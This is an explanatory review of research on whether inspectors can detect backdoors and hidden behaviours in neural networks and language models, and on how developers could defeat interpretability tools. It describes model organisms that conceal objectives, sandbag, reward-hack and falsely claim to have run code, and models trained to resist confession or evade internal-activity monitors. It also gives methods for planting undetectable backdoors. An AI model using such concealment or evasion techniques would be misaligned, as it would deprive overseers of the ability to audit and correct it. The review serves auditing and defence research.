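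The closest published case of tampering involves a sparse autoencoder that someone else supplies. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026, *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*) altered sparse autoencoders for three language models and left the models unchanged. When a model ran with the altered autoencoder in place, it added a harmless line of code that the user hadn't asked for. In one version, it was meant to do this only when the prompt contained a particular cue, such as a year. The success rate varied between models and layers.

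The researchers changed only what the decoder rebuilt from the list of features. They left the encoder unchanged, so the same internal activity still produced exactly the same list. Several standard measures of the dictionary's quality changed relatively little even when the backdoor worked well, so an inspector who relied on them could miss the backdoor.

In this case the features still accurately reflected the model's activity, and the dictionary changed the model's behaviour. A developer trying to hide something would instead want to alter the model so that it behaves as before but produces misleading features. Still, Ahlers and colleagues' result gives inspectors good reason to be wary of dictionaries supplied by the developer, and to test what a feature does as well as when it is active.

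## Are there things no inspection could find?

Some things are impossible to find, at least for certain networks and kinds of inspection. In the experiments so far, researchers usually altered a network to defeat a known method, so a better method might have revealed what they did. But several mathematical results show that better methods won't always be enough. An explanation can leave out so much of a function that nobody could reconstruct the rest. Several mechanisms can fit the same evidence equally well. A developer can also hide a behaviour behind a mathematical problem as hard as breaking a code.

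### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues asked what an inspector could learn from a perfect version of feature visualisation. This version always finds the input that activates a unit most and the input that activates it least, and reports both along with their activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The inspector then has to predict the unit's activation on a new input. An inspector who always guesses the midpoint is never wrong by more than

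$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}.$$

The researchers proved that if the inspector knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network, no way of reading the visualisation can guarantee predictions that are wrong by less than half the unit's activation range. For every unit, there is another with exactly the same visualisation for which the inspector's prediction is wrong by at least that much on some input. The inspector also can't be sure whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the developer trained the network in the usual way doesn't help.

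A small family of functions shows why:

$$f_a(x_1,x_2) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2, \qquad 0<a<1,$$

where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. All of these functions are lowest at $(0,0)$, where they equal 0, and highest at $(1,1)$, where they equal 1. They therefore share a single visualisation. But at $(1,0)$ the output is $a$, which could be 0.1 or 0.9. With $a=0.1$ the function mostly ignores $x_1$, and with $a=0.9$ it mostly relies on it.

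Geirhos and colleagues list ten kinds of function, and only constants and straight lines with a single input allow reliable predictions from a visualisation. For a straight line with a single input, the visualisation gives two points, which determine the whole line. For functions that can't change quickly, an inspector can at least tell whether the output is closer to its highest or lowest value.

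An inspector who can run $f_a$ needs only one more query, at $(1,0)$, to find $a$. The theorem therefore limits only what the inspector can conclude from the extremes. But a real unit may depend on thousands of pixels, so the inspector won't learn much from a few more queries.

### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a similar result for methods such as SHAP. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$, like SHAP's, add up to the gap between the model's output and its average output for a reference population:

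$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,f(X).$$

A method is linear if it treats each function in a sum of separate one-input functions as it would treat that function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when one input increases slightly. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the probability that the inspector answers correctly for the least favourable model whose output rises, and let $p_{\text{fall}}$ be the same for models whose output falls. An inspector who relies only on the scores can't do better than

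$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \leq 1,$$

which a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to telling a model that reacts to an input from one that ignores it.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, and that the reference population includes some values outside the range the inspector is asking about. It also assumes that the models are flexible enough to follow different straight-line pieces outside that range, as ordinary ReLU networks can. Under these assumptions, Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can have any behaviour near $x$ together with any score, because the score also depends on how the model behaves far from $x$.

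This can happen even with very simple models. Take $f(x) = ax^2 - x$ and ask whether the output rises at $x=1$. The slope there is $2a-1$, so it rises if $a$ is above 0.5. If half the reference population is at $-0.8$ and half at $0.8$, the SHAP score is

$$f(1) - \mathbb{E}f(X) = (a-1) - 0.64a = 0.36a - 1,$$

which is positive only if $a$ is above about 2.8. With $a=1$, the slope is 1 but the score is $-0.64$. An inspector who takes the negative score to mean that increasing $x$ would lower the output is wrong.

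If $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution, the score has the wrong sign about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues state that this happens at least a quarter of the time in such families whenever the reference population's average of $x^n$ lies between ½ and 1, where $n$ is the power in the formula. But if the whole reference population is at $0.8$, the average of $x^2$ is 0.64, which meets this condition, and the score has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The result seems to need a further condition, such as a reference population that averages zero.

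The plain gradient answers this question correctly because it measures the slope at $x$. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish sensitive from insensitive models if the changes to the input are small enough. For larger changes, they recommend running the model many times with different values of the input, which tests sensitivity directly and doesn't require the score.

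### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even an inspector who knows a network's outputs for every input may not know how the network computes them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen standards. To test whether circuit explanations are identifiable, they trained networks small enough to search exhaustively.

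One of their networks computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It could also look separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers first found 85 circuits that could compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then looked for logic gates that matched the activity of each circuit's units, and found an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

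They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for units that carried out each step. To test a match, they replaced the units' activity with their activity on a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different arrangements. An intervention test can therefore support several incompatible explanations of the same network.

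Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but this effect levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

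These numbers exaggerate the disagreement in some ways. Two explanations count as different even if they only place the same algorithm in different units. The circuit search also tests whether part of the network can do the task alone, not whether the whole network relies on that part. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards that would also account for the parts an explanation leaves out.

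They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network's behaviour could use any explanation that works. An inspector has more reason to care, because explanations that agree on the tested inputs might imply different behaviour on others. A developer could then offer whichever explanation looks most harmless.

### When the stand-in doesn't match

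Reading a language model's features from a stand-in, such as a sparse autoencoder, adds another source of error. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies how robust these stand-ins are to rephrasing. In one example, the most active features for a request about culturing a pathogen described pathogens, but after a small change of wording they described workplace culture.

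The researchers compared the 20 most active features before and after each change to a sentence, for nine stand-ins across five families of language model. When they replaced one word with a synonym, the two lists in the worst layer shared roughly 8 to 17 features, depending on the stand-in. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the lists shared roughly 2 to 11.

Ladner and Althoff also introduced a way to prove how closely a stand-in matches the model. For a sparse autoencoder, they require that

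$$\|h - \mathrm{SAE}(h)\|_\infty \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}.$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is a set that contains the model's internal activity for many rewordings of a sentence, and $\delta$ is the largest error allowed in any single number. A verification program finds a $\delta$ that it can prove is large enough. In GPT-2, an older language model, the stand-ins matched later layers less closely than earlier ones. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders for this test reduced the proven error by about 90%.

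That improvement helped the lists of features much less. Even after retraining, the researchers could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive every rewording in the set. This may be partly because the model itself reacts to wording, since changing a single word changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. Some of the changes in the features may therefore accurately reflect changes in the model.

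A small $\delta$ doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. The test compares the autoencoder's input with its output, and two dictionaries could both reconstruct the input well using different features. Like Li and colleagues, Ladner and Althoff tampered only with the text, not the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

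Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. Suppose a test $A$ examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|$$

is negligible. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and negligible means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. For black-box undetectability, $A$ can only query the model. For white-box undetectability, $A$ receives a complete description of the model, including all its weights.

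The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor so that nobody without the key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing examples of altered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

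Reading the weights doesn't help an inspector find such an input either, but it may reveal that the backdoor exists, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the added parts in this case. An inspector could see a suspicious mechanism but be unable to trigger it.

The white-box theorems cover far fewer models. They apply to networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws the hidden weights at random and trains only the output weights. For hidden units that compute cosines, the theorem relies on the difficulty of certain lattice problems, which concern high-dimensional grids. Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. For ReLU units, the proof relies instead on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which involves detecting a faint pattern in noisy data when only a few variables carry the pattern.

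Under these assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and the training data. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers, so an inspector who checked the data and the training code would find nothing wrong.

These theorems all concern inputs that someone makes with the key. They don't show that a developer could hide discrimination against ordinary applicants, which would still be visible in the model's decisions.

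### Extensions and exceptions

Later researchers extended the white-box results to more models, but each extension has restrictions. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) allow any training method, as long as the developer then obfuscates the network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is very hard to understand. The proof assumes one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation that remains far too slow for practical use. Honest networks must be obfuscated too, and a regulator could refuse to accept obfuscated networks.

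*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that some deep networks can contain backdoors that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not detect. The proof requires the first layer to compress $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers using fixed random weights. In the remaining layers, small changes in input must produce small changes in output, and large changes must produce large ones. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range.

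The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, but under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them efficiently. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing how to find these pairs, so the weights contain almost nothing unusual for an inspector to detect.

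The guarantee isn't perfect, since a test with unlimited computing power could have an advantage of up to roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the number of values in the first layer's output. Ignoring some smaller factors, the limit is 0.1 if the first layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 numbers. Reducing it to 0.01 would require 10,000 inputs for every number in that layer's output.

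Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 backdoor for cosine networks, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. People without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well as the backdoor does, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power over the network.

| Result | Models covered | What the inspector can use | Assumptions |
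|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Any trained classifier | Queries | One-way functions exist |
| Same paper | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Same paper | One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Weights and training data | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models | Weights | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist |
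| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and the other restrictions above | Weights and unlimited computing | None for hiding the backdoor; cryptographic assumptions for its usefulness |

An inspector might be more likely to recognise a trigger when it arrives than to find it in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker alters a function so that its answer changes on one randomly chosen trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

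With unlimited computing power, the best success rate a defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right).$$

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the formula is correct up to a constant factor. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the product of the two is 0.001 and the defender almost always wins. With the same backdoor and a VC dimension of a billion, the product is 1,000 and the guarantee is no better than random guessing.

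Defenders with limited computing power can do well if the functions are easy to learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence works for all reasonably sized circuits, again under cryptographic assumptions. Their game also favours the defender because the trigger is random, while a real developer could choose one that is especially hard to recognise.

A developer might try to plant a backdoor through the training data alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this can't give the backdoor the protection of a secret key if the rule for recognising triggers affects training only through the labels on the examples. Training can't install a rule that is too hard to learn, and if it can teach the model the rule, an inspector with equally many labelled examples can use the same procedure to learn it.

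Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem. But the inspector needs labelled examples of triggers, which may be difficult to get. The theorem also doesn't show how to detect a backdoor, and it doesn't cover a developer who can edit the weights directly.

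### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

A proof that some misleading network exists doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether it does for feature attribution by training ten networks on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how the output would respond.

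SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. LIME and gradient methods did better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image test covered only single pixels, so a heat map might still correctly mark a larger region. But the failures the theorem predicts weren't limited to specially built networks.

The worst case also matters more when a developer chooses the network, because a developer can build networks that ordinary training might never produce. For example, Geirhos and colleagues built altered classifiers whose visualisations give little idea of how the networks respond to photographs.

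The objection is more convincing for undetectable backdoors. As *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out, the 2022 white-box theorems cover single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines precisely what a clean network looks like. Large trained models have no such standard, which makes it harder to prove that a backdoor in one is undetectable. But the inspector also has less to compare the weights with, so the lack of a proof is only mildly reassuring.

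### Networks built for inspection

Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks with a structure that makes explanations of them reliable. Their own theorem shows that this would be demanding. Even an inspector who knows that a unit's activation is a weighted sum of several inputs can't work out the weights from the activation's highest and lowest points, as the family $f_a$ showed. So the structure has to suit the inspection method as well as be simple.

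Decision trees are a more encouraging example. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions that an inspector can follow. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if all inputs are equally likely, a defender can recognise triggers in a reasonably small tree about as quickly as the tree can process one input. Nobody has shown that a system as capable as a modern language model could have a structure this easy to follow.

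Other useful structures may do nothing to stop a developer from hiding a backdoor. Some researchers limit how sharply a network's output can change so that small changes to the input are less likely to fool it. The networks that Bogdanov and colleagues studied have such a limit after the first layer, but a dishonest trainer can still give them an undetectable backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

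An inspector may not need to find a backdoor to stop it from working. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They answer each question by asking the model other, randomly chosen questions.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of its sums wrong. You can find 37 + 45 without asking for it directly by picking a random number, such as 20. You ask the program for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20, then ask it to add the results, 57 and 25. If all three answers are correct, the result is 82. This happens at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result will almost certainly give the right answer. The method works even if someone has tampered with the program's answer to 37 + 45, because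 you never ask for that sum.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some prediction tasks. If the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the inputs, a user can get clean answers one at a time. If they are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions of only a few inputs, the user can produce a clean model. Both methods need only queries to the original model, and they work even if the backdoor is impossible to detect.

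The assumptions are mainly about the correct answers, so a dishonest developer can't break them by changing the model. But they are strong: the correct label for a photograph is nothing like a linear function of its pixels, and it is hard to see how the method would apply to most of what people ask language models. Cleaning the model also has to take fewer resources than training a new one, or the user could train a new one instead.

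The 2022 paper offers a less demanding defence, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This works if the correct answers change smoothly and the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A developer who knows how much noise the user will add can counter it by making the model give the wrong answer throughout the area around a chosen input. The 2024 methods avoid this problem because they query the model on random inputs from the whole population instead of inputs close to the original.

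None of these methods shows an inspector what the developer did. They also don't remove bias already in the data used as correct answers. If a lender's past decisions were discriminatory and the user treats them as correct, a cleaned model can discriminate in the same way.

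## Do inspectors with access to a model's internals find what was planted?

Inspectors with access to a model's internals find some planted behaviours but miss many others, and they often do about as well without that access. The evidence comes from exercises in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group, or a program, looks for it. The first group knows what it planted, so it can check whether the search succeeded.

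In most of these exercises, the people who planted the behaviour hid it from ordinary tests or direct questions, but not from the tools that read the model's internals. A developer who wanted to conceal something would have a reason to hide it from those tools too, so most of the success rates are probably higher than an inspector could expect against such a developer.

### Backdoors in image classifiers

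In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50 classifier. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face pasted onto the picture. Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin applied to the whole picture. The other four were ordinary objects, so the network might label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada.

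The researchers tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained the trigger, a small patch, and checked whether the heat maps marked it. Most methods did little or no better than a program that only marks edges. An inspector would be worse off, because they wouldn't know the trigger and would probably have no pictures of it.

They also tested nine methods that produce images of possible triggers without needing examples of them, including several kinds of feature visualisation. They split 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Everyone tried to pick each trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people succeed more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers.

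Visualising internal units did not help much. Casper and colleagues visualised the ten units that most raised the score of the backdoor's target category, but people learned less from these pictures than from visualisations of the category's own output unit. The researchers suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that visualising single units also produces distracting pictures of unrelated things.

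The researchers did not try to hide these backdoors from the tools. They chose triggers that people would easily recognise, and note that planted backdoors tend to create strong associations, which may make them easier to find than real faults. A real inspector also has no list of eight options to choose from, but an expert with more time might do better than the survey participants.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger effort called TrojAI. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran the programme from 2020. Test teams planted backdoors, also called trojans, in models for images, text and other tasks, and research teams built detectors that examined the finished models.

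Two approaches emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the detector had a set of reference models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach, especially on larger models.

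Trigger inversion can detect a backdoor without producing anything a person can recognise. One such method, TABOR, was among the least helpful to participants in the study by Casper and colleagues, although it had earlier recovered triggers of only a few pixels.

The TrojAI teams also found "natural" trojans, which nobody had planted. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows in fields may rely on the grass to recognize cows. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Natural trojans also give a developer who did plant a trigger an excuse, because an inspector who finds it can't easily show that it was planted.

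Reese and colleagues are much less optimistic about large language models, and judge the traditional detection methods obsolete for them. There are too many possible inputs to search, and a trigger might be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a particular word. Detectors built for images also often failed on language, and the teams had to work hard to adapt them.

The programme describes a trojan as dormant in normal testing, which hides it from behavioural tests but not necessarily from weight analysis or trigger inversion. The theorems on undetectable backdoors concern developers who set out to defeat every efficient test.

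### Language models that won't confess

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams with different kinds of access to the model look for it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to reward. According to *AuditBench*, three of the four teams found the objective.

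That result alone doesn't show how much the sparse autoencoder, or any other single tool, contributed. The exercise also used methods that don't need the model's internals. In one, the inspector gets the model to write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to keep out of its replies.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team searched ten models for those that were deliberately underperforming. Black-box access was not enough to identify them. Sparse autoencoders and some other methods showed promise, but the researchers tried these only after they knew which models were sandbagging. One team and ten models were also too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

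*AuditBench* provides more data because its investigator is a language model that can repeat the search many times. The benchmark has 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. To make the four versions, the researchers taught the behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess using either a more effective or a less effective method.

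The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the search as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 searches for each model and tool. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| Extra tool | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
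| None, only ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatically generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Finishing a reply that someone else began, with automatically generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

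The three best tools were all black-box tools, but they require the inspector to control the format of the prompt, which a normal chat window doesn't allow. A developer could refuse this control while still allowing ordinary queries.

The five internal tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. After the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

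A sparse autoencoder helped the investigator find one planted behaviour, but two of the black-box tools helped more. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With ordinary chat, the investigator found this in one of 16 runs on one such model. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in eight runs. With either of the two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 runs.

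In another case, models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, but behaved normally with everyone else. None of the internal tools helped. When the investigator had the models write the user's messages, the models wrote as fictional Anthropic employees. This revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Separating the tool from the questions

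A tool that inspects a model's internals can seem useful even when questioning the model would have revealed the same thing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to separate what such tools contribute from what questioning reveals. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each model's hidden rule used one to four of those facts.

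A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, and a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts. The rest were not trained to explain themselves. An automated inspector saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, then had to predict the model's decisions in 90 other cases.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $D$ be the decisions the inspector has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision in that case. If $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the highest accuracy anyone could reach with the given information, then

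$$0 \leq \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}.$$

The quantity $I$ measures what the tool's output reveals about the decision beyond what the inspector could already work out. If $I$ is 0.005 in natural-logarithm units, the tool can add at most 5 percentage points. The gain can't be negative for an ideal inspector, who would ignore a useless tool, but real inspectors can do worse with a tool than without it, as they did with honesty steering in *AuditBench*.

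The table shows the percentage of decisions that the inspector predicted correctly.

| What the inspector had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient scores for each fact | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching, a related attribution method | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
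| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its explanation was correct. When the explanation was missing or misleading, the two attribution methods added about 3 to 5 points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing added almost nothing.

The researchers then measured how well each tool's scores separated the facts in the rule from the other facts. The attribution scores did this fairly well, but the autoencoder scores did no better than chance. Several tools' scores depended mainly on which fact was being scored, such as the car's colour, and little on whether that fact affected the decision.

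Knowing what kind of rule to look for also helped. A simple program built on the assumption that the models used decision trees, and given only the ten decisions, scored between 76.3% and 78.5%, about as well as the language-model inspector with gradient scores. Real inspectors would usually lack this advantage because they rarely know the form of what they are looking for.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

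Planting a behaviour may leave traces that make it easier to find. *AuditBench* acknowledges this as a limitation, since training a model on a narrow task can change a small and fairly readable part of its internal activity. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Would this change your answer?* by studying unexpected behaviours in ordinary language models.

For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, apparently because the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 answers.

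Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The predictor could read the conversation and consult one interpretability tool up to five times, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two kinds of model trained to describe internal activity in words. None of the tools improved the predictions.

The result held with predictors from three companies. The researchers also had another AI system spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, without success. The tools usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. One tool's output contained an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

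Internal access could still be useful for understanding such behaviours. The researchers didn't let the predictor change the model's internal activity, because that would have come too close to running the experiment itself. An inspector could make such changes, and could also run a behavioural test by editing the prompt and seeing what happened.

### Does it matter how the behaviour was planted?

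In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 versions of a language model with planted medical biases. Some were more likely to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, some chose more aggressive treatment for young patients, and some chose lower doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor started with ten of the model's answers to cases where the bias could appear, then had 15 turns to investigate. Another language model scored its conclusion from 1 to 5.

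The auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three internal tools helped with the racial bias, but steering the model towards honesty lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21. Without internal tools, the auditor did much better when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. A developer who wanted to hide a bias would presumably try to prevent such mentions, but these models were not trained to avoid them.

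The training method also seems to affect what the tools can find. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the *Pando* models on the same rules with a different method, and the new versions kept more of the original model's general ability. The logit lens, which reads a model's internal activity as if it were about to produce the next word, tended to improve more on models that had recovered more ability. Some of the poor results in *Pando* may therefore come from damage to the models. But the evidence is only a correlation, and in the medical models, whether it was positive or negative depended on the bias.

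### Are the tools or the agents at fault?

One reply to these results is that the tools produce useful evidence that automated inspectors don't know how to use, and *AuditBench* supports it. Its three best tools performed about the same as ordinary chat when the investigator wrote the prompts itself. Their success rates rose from about 35% to between 52% and 58% when another model wrote a varied set of prompts. The investigator had the same kind of access in both cases, so most of the benefit came from making the tools easier to use.

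The investigator also failed to use evidence it already had. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of testing for this kind of cheating. A human expert might have followed up on those features.

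But better use of the tools would not fix everything. *AuditBench* had already filtered the internal tools' output in several stages to make it easier to use. In *Pando*, the autoencoder scores failed to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones even when the researchers analysed them directly, without an agent. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, and how much each matters probably depends on the behaviour.

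### Using the weights without reading them

An inspector with access to a model's weights can also retrain the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a copy on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour, but allow only a small, random share of its adjustable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it openly with fewer changes than a model without it.

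If $e_p$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a fraction $p$ of these parameters, and $e_1$ is the result after training all of them, the score is

$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

For instance, the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With 5% of the parameters, it scored 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs. Other researchers had searched extensively and found prompts that trigger the false claims, but none that trigger the other two behaviours.

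The method also separated seven *AuditBench* models from the model they were based on, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. The test was easier than a real audit because Kane and colleagues had chosen models that clearly showed their hidden behaviour before the retraining.

An inspector still has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for, and needs another model or behaviour for comparison. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit. The models weren't trained to resist it, so the results don't show how it would perform against a developer who expected it.

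### When the developer is hiding something

*AuditBench* offers a little evidence that concealment can make internal tools less useful. Its stronger training against confession was meant to change what the models said, but it also had this effect on the tools. One possible reason is that investigators usually have to confirm a clue from an internal tool by questioning the model. If the model reveals nothing, even a correct clue can look like a false lead.

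The *Pando* results need similar caution. Some of those models gave misleading verbal explanations, but nobody had altered them to mislead the attribution methods. The methods that helped most in *Pando* belong to the same broad family as the saliency methods that Heo, Anders and their colleagues fooled in image classifiers. A developer might be able to fool such methods in a language model too, since the models in *Neural Chameleons* learned to evade other monitors of their internal activity.

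## How can an inspector detect or prevent manipulation?

An inspector can catch many of the published manipulations by using a second method that the developer did not prepare for. A developer who expects the second method may be able to prepare for it too, so the stronger countermeasures limit the developer's choices. They are also harder for the inspector to carry out. Comparing two pictures of a unit requires only the network and some photographs, but checking whether someone has changed a model requires a trustworthy earlier copy, and confirming that the audited model is the one customers use requires the developer's cooperation.

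### Comparing two pictures of the same unit

The easiest check is to compare a unit's top-activating images with its feature visualisation. In 2023, Nanfack and colleagues replaced the top-activating photographs for a whole layer of AlexNet, but the feature visualisations stayed largely the same. An inspector who saw goldfish in the photographs and something like a cat in the visualisation would have a reason to investigate.

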